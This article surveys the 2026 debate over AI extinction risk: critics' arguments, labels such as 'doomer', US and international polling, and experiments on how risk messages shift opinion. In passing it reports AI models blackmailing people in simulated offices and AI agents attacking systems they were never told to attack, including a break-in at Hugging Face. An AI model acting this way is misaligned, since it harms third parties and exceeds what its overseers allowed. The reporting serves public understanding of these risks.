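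Amodei answers that stopping would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Someone who sincerely believed this would keep building and warning, but so would someone who only wanted money and attention. Continuing to build is therefore poor evidence of what the company's leaders believe, and people tend to judge them by what they already think of technology companies. Quartz accepted Amodei's description of the industry as caught in a trap, but added that he was standing in it, "collecting revenue".

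Leaders could also believe there is a substantial risk, such as 10%, and think the benefits justify it. That position is consistent, but it is not very reassuring to the people who would bear the risk without being asked. Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" was effective partly because it described this position accurately without accusing anyone of lying.

### "It distracts from present harms"

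Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, argued in October 2023 that putting hypothetical harms first shifts money and lawmakers' limited time away from existing ones. People have already lost jobs or gone to jail because of faulty AI systems.

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) goes further and treats the distraction as deliberate. He begins with the American cigarette companies that met in December 1953 and decided to answer bad news about smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies protect themselves differently, by flooding the debate with possible future risks. This argument is hard to reconcile with the charge of regulatory capture, unless the companies want rules for future systems and none for the products they sell now.

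The evidence that warnings of extinction distract from ordinary social harms is mixed. At the British summit on AI safety in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk were about catastrophic dangers or closely related ones. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, also covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's own organization $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. Ordinary social harms also got about seven times as much news coverage as existential ones, which counts against the claim. The news figures can't show what newspapers would have printed without those warnings, but researchers have tested the claim more directly in experiments.

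The two kinds of harm also often call for the same remedies. Independent testing and mandatory incident reports would help guard against harm from both biased hiring systems and swarms of AI agents.

### "It's science fiction"

People who dismiss the warnings often compare them to films about murderous machines, which are much older than the research. The comparison alone doesn't show that the warnings are wrong, since novelists also wrote about atomic bombs and trips to the Moon before either was possible. Jascha Bareis and colleagues make a more careful criticism, based on a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. According to Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026), they found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", including speculative calculations of tipping points, and a habit of describing AI systems as if they were people.

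In 2023 Andreessen similarly asked what the testable hypothesis was and what result would show it to be false. That was a fair challenge to the thought experiments of the time. By 2026 parts of the argument had become testable. Researchers can measure how often a model blackmails someone in a simulated office, or whether agents attack systems they were never told to attack. Much of this work appeared in company and institute reports, which a review of academic journals would mostly miss.

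No AI system has come close to taking control from people, so the last step of the argument is still untested. The claim that a capable, misaligned system would succeed is an extrapolation, and Bareis and colleagues are right to object when writers present it as a calculation.

### "Earlier alarms were false"

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared people would misuse the model. It released the full version that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 struggled to stay on topic for a page, and sceptics of AI warnings have cited the episode ever since.

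Sacks made a more ambitious version of the argument in August 2025, when he was the White House's adviser on AI. He wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", arguing that they had predicted one leading model would improve itself and leave all others behind, whereas the best models from several companies were about equally good. He was right about the companies, which are still only months apart. But he declared the matter settled too early, before METR reported on the acceleration at Anthropic.

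A quiet period is stronger evidence against some warnings than others. If someone says a new model will cause a wave of fraud within months and no such wave follows, they were wrong. The absence of a catastrophe is much weaker evidence against a small risk spread over many years. If there is a 10% chance of disaster within a decade, spread evenly, three years will pass without one about 97% of the time. If there is no danger at all, they will pass without one 100% of the time. Because those figures are so close, three quiet years are almost no evidence about which is true.

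However, false alarms make later warnings less credible. People who heard that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release had some reason to dismiss the same warning from Anthropic about Mythos Preview seven years later, even though that model was unusually good at writing exploits.

### "China will win"

On September 13, 2026, reporters asked Trump about a slowdown at his golf course in Ireland. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". He allowed that "we could put guardrails", but said negative forces were "bringing up things that won't happen". In the remarks The Times of Israel printed, he did not say which things he meant or how he knew they wouldn't happen.

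Trump gave no evidence for his prediction that the feared events won't happen. His point about China is a separate argument against slowing down, and it is much stronger. If the United States slowed down and China didn't, a government that doesn't answer to voters could gain a decisive military advantage. Amodei largely agrees, which is why he wants any slowdown without China to be shorter than the American lead.

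But "whoever wins AI wins" assumes that the winner can control what it has built, which safety researchers doubt. If they are right, a country gains nothing by skipping safety work to finish first. Altman, whose company would lose from a Chinese victory, wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

### Zuckerberg's alternative

Zuckerberg made the most developed case of any company head against a coordinated slowdown. He thinks each company should slow down on its own when it needs to. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes him as saying that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely. He wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months without first asking its rivals to do the same. He also argued that companies face large legal liability for harm, and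 Kitson's *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (2026) reports his argument that people won't want agents that disobey them. The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he was still making the case ten days later.

Customers punish companies for faults they notice. But they have less reason to care about harm to strangers, and Hugging Face was not the customer OpenAI's agents were working for. Customers also cannot reject a model that a company uses only internally.

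Liability is also limited, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of an accident that would cost the world $10 trillion. The average damage is $100 billion, but the company's own average loss is only $10 billion. It will take risks that it would refuse if it had to pay for all the damage, and the gap between the damage and its own loss grows with the size of the disaster.

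Zuckerberg's position also has a legal advantage. Constantin (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, points out that Zuckerberg's reasons match the argument in the consumers' antitrust lawsuit against four of his rivals. Zuckerberg is also closer to Amodei than readers of the headlines might think. He wrote that companies should spend most of their computing power on serving people "rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement". The two men disagree mainly about whether companies will hold back without an agreement.

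### Who took the warnings seriously

People on both the left and the right have taken alarm. Sanders, on the left, wants to pause AI development. In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a law that would require developers to submit advanced systems to a government testing programme. Bannon signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, as did the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said that in the most extreme cases people could lose control of AI completely, though he added that nobody should lose sleep over it.

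Religious leaders have mostly raised concerns broader than extinction. Sanchis lists Pope Leo XIV's warnings about the dehumanizing effects of AI among the most prominent interventions of early 2026. The pope also condemned the use of AI to direct warfare. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the call for a prohibition. After Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed companies run entirely by AI agents, the historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the Financial Times in June 2026 that such companies could exploit legal and political systems with no person to hold responsible.

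Campaign groups such as PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, have held street protests about the dangers of AI. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Like Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, he thought that AI could cause a catastrophe, but he concluded that the company should stop developing it.

This range of supporters makes it hard to dismiss the worry as partisan. It doesn't show that the worry is correct, since few of the supporters have technical expertise and most relied on the same researchers.

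### "Doomer" and other labels

Opponents of the warnings often call the people who give them "doomers". The word suggests a gloomy temperament or a belief that disaster is certain, which shifts attention from their claims about AI to their personalities. It also groups together people with very different views, such as Yudkowsky, who wants a ban on superintelligence, and Amodei, whose company builds frontier models. In his remark about "Doomer narratives", Sacks attributed to the whole group a prediction that only some of them had made.

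Amodei also used the word in his January essay, where he warned against "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. This lets him present himself as a moderate, while people who think AI is mostly harmless call him a doomer.

The phrase "AI panic" has a similar effect, but people who use it are blaming the press. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote a book about the media's turn against technology companies, uses it in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, where she argues that coverage of AI has been far more extreme than coverage of social media. A panic is an overreaction, so anyone who accepts the phrase has already accepted that the alarm is excessive. The phrase doesn't fit the data from before mid-2026 well, because so few articles mentioned existential risk.

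"Accelerationist" began as a name that some supporters of fast AI development chose for themselves, often in the form "e/acc", for effective accelerationism. They call their opponents "decels". Safety campaigners now use "accelerationist" as a criticism, sometimes of people like Zuckerberg who only reject a coordinated slowdown. Calling someone an industry "shill", like calling them a "doomer", offers a reason why they hold a view without addressing whether the view is right.

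## What polls show about public concern

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, and large majorities want safety rules for it. But when pollsters ask an open-ended question about the country's most important problem, almost nobody mentions AI.

AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026, about two weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. The margin of error is 2.9 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 61 and 67%. A simple random sample of this size would have a margin of about 2.1 points at 95% confidence. AP-NORC's is larger mainly because pollsters weight answers to make the sample resemble the population, which makes the estimates less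 precise. For a group that makes up half the sample, such as women, the margin would be about 4 points.

A poll's margin of error covers only chance variation in who is sampled, not the effect of question wording, which in polls about AI is often much larger.

### Is AI moving too fast?

Several other pollsters have asked about the speed of AI development. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 5,119 adults. YouGov asked twice for The Economist, and Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports registered voters' answers.

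| Poll | Date in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | May 9–11 | 71% | – | 2% |
| YouGov | May 29–June 1 | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| Fox News | – | about 60% | about 30% | 6% |

The main result is nearly the same across pollsters, but the smaller figures differ more. This is partly because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three answers. The table shows no clear rise in concern during the year, but the polls used different questions and samples, so a rise would be hard to detect.

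The gap between the parties differs from poll to poll. In September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. In YouGov's poll at the start of June, the gap was 5 points, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans. President Trump rejected a slowdown between the two polls, which may have changed some Republicans' views, but the pollster and the question were also different.

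Republicans had more often been concerned about AI than Democrats since 2021, but both parties are now at about 50%, according to a Pew analysis reposted as *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively has shifted in a similar way. In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence. In February 2026, under Trump, the figures were 61% and 74%. Some of these answers probably reflect people's opinions of the president rather than of AI.

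Age differences in views on AI's pace are even less consistent across polls. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), the Associated Press story on the AP-NORC poll, reports more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. The Fox News poll found the reverse, and in YouGov's poll adults under 45 were more likely than older ones to call the pace about right (28% against 18%).

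People who answer "too fast" may also mean something different from what AI safety researchers mean by it. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, whose main worry is that driverless trucks will take his job. He also brought up the film *Terminator*. A teacher in Utah wanted protection for children and privacy. Neither talked about whether evaluations can keep up with new models, and a poll with three possible answers can't separate these reasons.

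### Human survival

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, reports that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

Two polls from around the start of June make the public look much calmer. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), written for the online magazine The Argument, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. YouGov showed people a statement adapted from Eliezer Yudkowsky, without naming him, that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence.

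| What the pollster asked about | Result |
|---|---|
| Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned, 25% not |
| Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% say it is likely |
| Whether everyone will die if anybody builds a superintelligence | 22% agree, 50% disagree |

The July incidents and September warnings came between the first poll in the table and the other two, and may account for some of the difference. But the questions differ so much that one person could, without contradiction, give the worried answer to the first and the calm answer to the others. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, the median answer among AI researchers in 2023, might well be concerned about it. They would still think it unlikely and reject Yudkowsky's claim.

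The 73% figure is therefore good evidence that most people don't dismiss the danger as absurd, but not that they expect it to happen. The 38% who said they were "very concerned" are probably a better guide to how many people take it seriously.

### What people want done

Quinnipiac also asked what AI companies in the United States should do and offered four answers. Thirty percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. On this question the public is closer to Amodei's pacing than to the campaigners' ban, although nearly a third would go further than he would.

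Support for rules is even broader. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. That result is weak evidence, because the word "guardrails" implies no tradeoff and few people oppose them. The better question included a tradeoff, and 86% still favoured making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed.

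When politicians discuss the drawbacks of slowing AI development, they talk most about losing to China. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development to manage the risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten chose the careful approach. The wording somewhat favored that option, since "careful" is an attractive word and the question did not say that China might win. But the AP-NORC poll found similar priorities. About 80% of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly less than half said so about competing with China.

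People are much less sure who should make the rules:

- In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. Only 3% trusted them a lot.
- Pew found in February that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024.
- In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. The rest were almost evenly split between Democrats (23%), Republicans (21%) and people who trusted both equally.

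These answers pose a problem for everyone who wants to slow AI down. The best-publicized warnings of 2026 came from company heads, whom three-quarters of the public distrust, and they propose regulation by a government that two-thirds of the public expect to do it badly. Still, low trust doesn't seem to make people want less regulation, and those who distrust the companies have more reason to want someone else to check their work.

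### People, agents, jobs and electricity

Quinnipiac asked respondents whether they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming it, and 52% chose people while 33% chose AI agents. Questions like this can mislead, because people who choose one danger may also worry about the other. In the same sample, 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least a quarter of all respondents had that concern but still worried more about human misuse. CBS News also found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

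More ordinary worries are at least as common. The table includes figures from *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), a March release with the same title as the September one, and from two Gallup surveys, *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) and *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026). The Pew figure on jobs is from June and appears in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

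| What people expect or worry about | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs within 10 years | 79% | Gallup |
| AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years | 71% | McClain and Park |
| AI will make their personal information less secure | 71% | Pew Research Center |
| They would oppose an AI data centre in their community | 65% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI may make their own job obsolete (employed adults) | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
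| Technology could make their own job obsolete (workers) | 27% | Saad |

Worry about jobs is growing. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. The share of employed people who feared for their own job rose from 21% to 30%. Saad reports a similar rise, of seven points in a year.

There is still a large gap between what people expect for the country and what they expect for themselves, and it appears in other questions too. In YouGov's poll, 41% expected AI's effects on the economy to be mostly or entirely negative and 17% mostly or entirely positive, but respondents were almost evenly divided about its effects on their own lives, with 37% expecting a positive effect and 35% a negative one. YouGov notes that Americans are generally more optimistic about their own lives than about other people's, so the gap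 isn't unique to AI. It may still help explain why widespread concern has so little effect, since people who expect AI to hurt somebody else have less reason to make it their top priority.

Electricity costs are a more immediate concern, because people get a power bill every month and can understand it without knowing anything about AI. Among the 65% who opposed a local data centre in March, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. That means about 47% of all adults objected because of electricity costs, more than the 38% who were very concerned about human survival in September. The comparison is rough, because Quinnipiac read out a list of reasons and people could agree with several.

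### The general mood, and the turn among young adults

The longest-running measure comes from Pew, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned and 9% were more excited. In 2021 the figures were 37% and 18%.

Nearly all of that change took place between December 2022, when 38% were more concerned, and August 2023, when 52% were. The figure has stayed between 50 and 52% since. Pew changed the question's wording after the first survey, in 2021. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, such as recognizing speech or pictures. The new wording can't explain the jump, because the 2022 survey already used it and got almost the same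 result as the 2021 survey.

The flat line since 2023 hides a good deal of movement. This is the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

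Between 2024 and 2026, concern rose by 16 points among adults under 30 and fell by 9 among those aged 50 to 64, changes that largely cancelled each other out. Adults under 30 had been the least concerned group by a clear margin in 2023, but by 2026 only people over 65 were more concerned than they were.

In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, and the latest rise was the largest in any age group. Over the past year, the share of adults under 30 who had no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41%. Because subgroups are small, one surprising figure for this age group could be due to chance, but these repeated increases make that unlikely.

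Expected job losses are probably part of the explanation. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years. Quinnipiac found that 81% of Generation Z (its label for adults born from 1997 on) expected this, compared with 57% of its oldest respondents. Lack of familiarity with AI is not a good explanation. Pew found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, about twice the share of older people. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything.

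On some questions, however, young people are no more negative than older people. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 35% of Generation Z were very concerned about AI, compared with 39% of baby boomers. YouGov found that adults under 45 were more likely to expect AI to have a good effect on their own lives than a bad one, while the opposite was true of older adults. The under-45 group includes many people in their thirties and early forties, whose views have changed much less in Pew's data. Together, the polls suggest that young adults have lost their former enthusiasm and are now about as wary as older people.

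Differences between men and women are steadier. In March, 44% of women and 32% of men told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned.

### Other countries

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, note that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed in 2025. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with about 50% in both the United States and Italy and 16% in South Korea, the lowest share.

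Pew did not survey China, but the polling company Ipsos did in 2024. In that poll, 83% of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The comparison needs care because Ipsos polls online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the population. Some respondents may also hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes. The question was also about products, and a person can like a translation app and still think that companies should not build a superintelligence. The 83% is therefore weak evidence about whether the Chinese public would support an agreement to slow down.

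People can both welcome AI and want rules for it. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. People in emerging economies trusted AI more than people in rich countries did, but 70% of respondents across all the countries thought AI needed regulation.

### How much the issue matters to people

All the poll questions so far mention AI. To measure salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, pollsters need a different kind of question. Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and offers no list of answers, as its July topline shows (Gallup, 2026), so respondents name whatever comes to mind.

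Americans rarely name AI as the country's most important problem. In Gallup's monthly *Most Important Problem* results, the category "Advancement of computers/technology" never got more than 1% between April and September 2026. That period includes the Hugging Face break-in, but Gallup began its September interviews on the 1st, a week before Coxon's resignation, so they may only partly reflect that month's calls for a slowdown. The results probably also miss some concern about AI, since someone who fears losing their job to it may answer "unemployment" or "the economy". Still, an issue on many people's minds would get more than 1%.

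In a survey for The Argument, Jain asked the same voters whether AI was likely to cause human extinction and which two issues were most important to them. Although 27% thought AI was likely to cause extinction, only 6% put it among their top two issues. One-quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who expected it.

The survey's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far. Respondents could list only two concerns, so they may have left out a third, and someone who can't pay the rent may reasonably put prices ahead of a disaster with no date. People also tend to rank issues they think politicians can do something about. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their lives. Many respondents may also never have thought about extinction before the pollster asked, and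 may have said "likely" without much conviction.

Voters had the same order of priorities in the midterm elections. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran mattered most to them in late October. People in other countries also mostly name problems they meet every day. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) found that the economy, work, governance and safety came first across 107 countries. According to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026), Gallup polled about 1,000 people in each country between March and October 2025, and Americans were unusual mainly in naming politics first.

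Majority support for a policy has less political influence when few voters base their vote on the issue. If 86% of voters want mandatory safety standards but only 6% care enough about AI for it to affect their vote, a politician who opposes the standards risks losing at most 6% of the vote. The loss would probably be smaller, because some of those voters would never have supported that politician anyway. Companies that lobby against the standards, meanwhile, have a constant interest in the issue.

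An issue can also become important to voters quickly. Jain compares AI to abortion before 2022, when polls showed that most Americans opposed ending the constitutional right to abortion, but not how strongly voters would react when the Supreme Court ended it. The comparison is a reason not to treat the 1% as permanent, but it isn't a forecast, because abortion was already a familiar issue with organized movements on both sides.

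### How the question changes the answer

Campaigners at the Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults in September and October 2025. The polling firm Bryson Gillette reports in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. A year later, after a summer of alarming news, only 30% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll chose the option of stopping development until someone could evaluate its safety.

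The two results can be reconciled because the polls asked different kinds of questions. Bryson Gillette asked people whether they supported or opposed each of several policies, so they could support as many as they liked, while Quinnipiac made them pick one. Many people who prefer to slow down would probably also support a pause if asked about it separately. If three-quarters of the 47% who chose slowing down in Quinnipiac's poll did so, the total in favour of a pause would be about 65%, almost exactly the campaigners' result.

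Bryson Gillette's respondents also had more to read first. They saw descriptions of "Expert-level" and "Superhuman" AI, which said that many researchers believe the step between the two could take only months or even weeks. Then they rated a list of benefits and a list of risks, including human extinction. The material included supporters' arguments, and 83% agreed that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI. But by the time people reached the question about a pause, they had spent several minutes thinking about dangers that most voters seldom consider. Their answers are useful to campaigners because they show what people might want after such an introduction, but they don't measure what the public wants now.

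Another weakness of letting people support several policies is that their "support" can be a very mild commitment. Among respondents who worked in AI or machine learning, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, but 52% supported unrestricted development, so some must have supported both. The number of AI and machine learning workers surveyed was presumably small.

Independent pollsters also get different answers from each other. In September, Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. Gallup asked about society in general and let people answer that the harm and good were equal, which 52% did, while 39% said more harm and 9% said more good. The two polls could therefore support opposite claims about whether most people think AI is harmful.

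People also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (July 2026) reported that 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, while 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. At least a fifth of them must have agreed with both statements. That is a sensible position, but it means either figure alone would be misleading.

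Respondents agreed just as readily with most statements in the YouGov poll that included Yudkowsky's sentence. Majorities agreed with the other four statements, which were adapted from the pope and from the heads of Google and OpenAI. Agreement ranged from 54% for Sam Altman's claim that AI will change jobs as earlier technologies did to 83% for the pope's point that AI doesn't know what love or friendship means. Yudkowsky's was the only statement that most people did not accept, and 50% disagreed with it. Because people tend to agree with poll statements, this is fairly strong evidence that the public, at least in early June, did not believe the most extreme form of the warning.

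## What experiments show about risk messages

Bryson Gillette's respondents read about AI's dangers before answering, but a poll like that can't show how much the reading changed their answers. Researchers can measure that with an experiment, in which they randomly split people into groups, show a warning to one group and something else (or nothing) to another, and ask everyone the same questions. Because the groups are random, a difference between them that is too large to be luck must come from the warning. Several tests of AI warnings lack the second group, which makes their results much harder to interpret.

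### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Critics such as Joy Buolamwini say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style would not differ between groups.

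The experiments ran in February, May and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. All were American except half of the May sample, who were British. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much impact it would have. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
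|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
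| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If 28 of every 100 readers moved up one step on the scale, the change would be +0.28. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had planned 69 tests, of which three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. The only sign that they distracted people from present harms was the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance. The fall did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated every statement instead of one per category. The June figures imply a true effect between roughly −0.2 and +0.4, which rules out a fall as large as May's. In February, the headlines even made people slightly more inclined to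 think that AI could cause present harms.

Participants in June also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

However, people can rate both dangers higher on a rating scale, while newspapers and regulators have to choose because front-page space and staff are limited. Buolamwini was talking mainly about money and lawmakers' time. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, noting that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding and regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, went through the institutional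 claim step by step and found it largely unsupported, because attention to present harms had not fallen and had sometimes grown. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, since attention might have grown even more without the talk of extinction. Warnings of extinction probably don't make ordinary people care less about bias or job losses, but it remains unproven whether they draw institutions' money and time away from those problems.

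### Human-like wording and a packet of bad news

Critics, including Bareis and colleagues in their review of academic papers, also object when writers describe AI systems as if they were people. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such wording affects readers in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They edited seven- or eight-page packets of ordinary articles about AI into two versions. One said that nobody fully understands how large models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Half the packets were about language models and half about recommendation systems, which choose what a streaming service suggests.

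Between January and May 2026, 718 Americans read these packets. They answered questions before and after reading, and had to pass a reading test. Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under another. A factor of 3 in favour of "no effect" would move someone from even odds to 75% confidence that there was none.

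Describing models in human-like terms had little or no effect. Of 13 measures, 12 favoured "no effect" and one was inconclusive. The wording might still matter after years of exposure, or have an effect too small to detect in a sample of this size. But campaigners probably gain little, at least immediately, by writing that a model "wants" something.

A separate group of 97 people read unedited excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. This brought the total to 815. The results were mixed:

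| Topic | Result after reading | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect on society | More negative | about 147,000 for a change |
| Whether testing can make AI safe | Less confident | 37 for a change |
| Whether people will lose control of AI | Inconclusive | – |
| Whether AI will replace human work | Little or no change | 7 for no change |
| Developers' responsibility for harm | Little or no change | 3.3 for no change |

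The figure of 147,000 means that a change almost certainly happened, though it may have been small. The result on loss of control was "inconclusive" because 97 people were too few to tell whether views had changed.

The result on society's future is also firmer than the one on safety testing. Hou and colleagues asked the same question about society before and after, but they asked different questions about testing and loss of control, in the same order for everyone. Some of the lost confidence in testing could therefore come from the second set of questions. The researchers also tested whether the change differed from zero, without comparing it to a control group, so people who guessed the study's purpose may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

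If the loss of confidence in testing is real, it is awkward for campaigners, because most of them want governments to require safety tests. Readers who decide that tests don't work might support something stricter, such as a ban, or might give up on the problem. Hou and colleagues did not ask about policy, so their results can't show which reaction is more common.

The articles may also have affected how people write. Participants described a chatbot conversation before and after reading, and used more human-like language afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but their Bayes factor is only 2.7, slightly lower than another that they call weak.

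### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, in a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Soares and Kestin compare the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

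The average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but attendees chose from seven ranges, and the smallest possible move in the middle of the scale was 20 points. Of the 89 attendees, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

People who knew least about the subject moved most:

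| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Nobody who claimed expertise became more worried, although that group's fall in worry comes from just two people. The pattern is plausible, since people learn less from an argument they have already heard. It also fits Field's experiment, in which AI experts hardly changed their minds after reading either warnings or a comparison article from WIRED that didn't mention existential risk.

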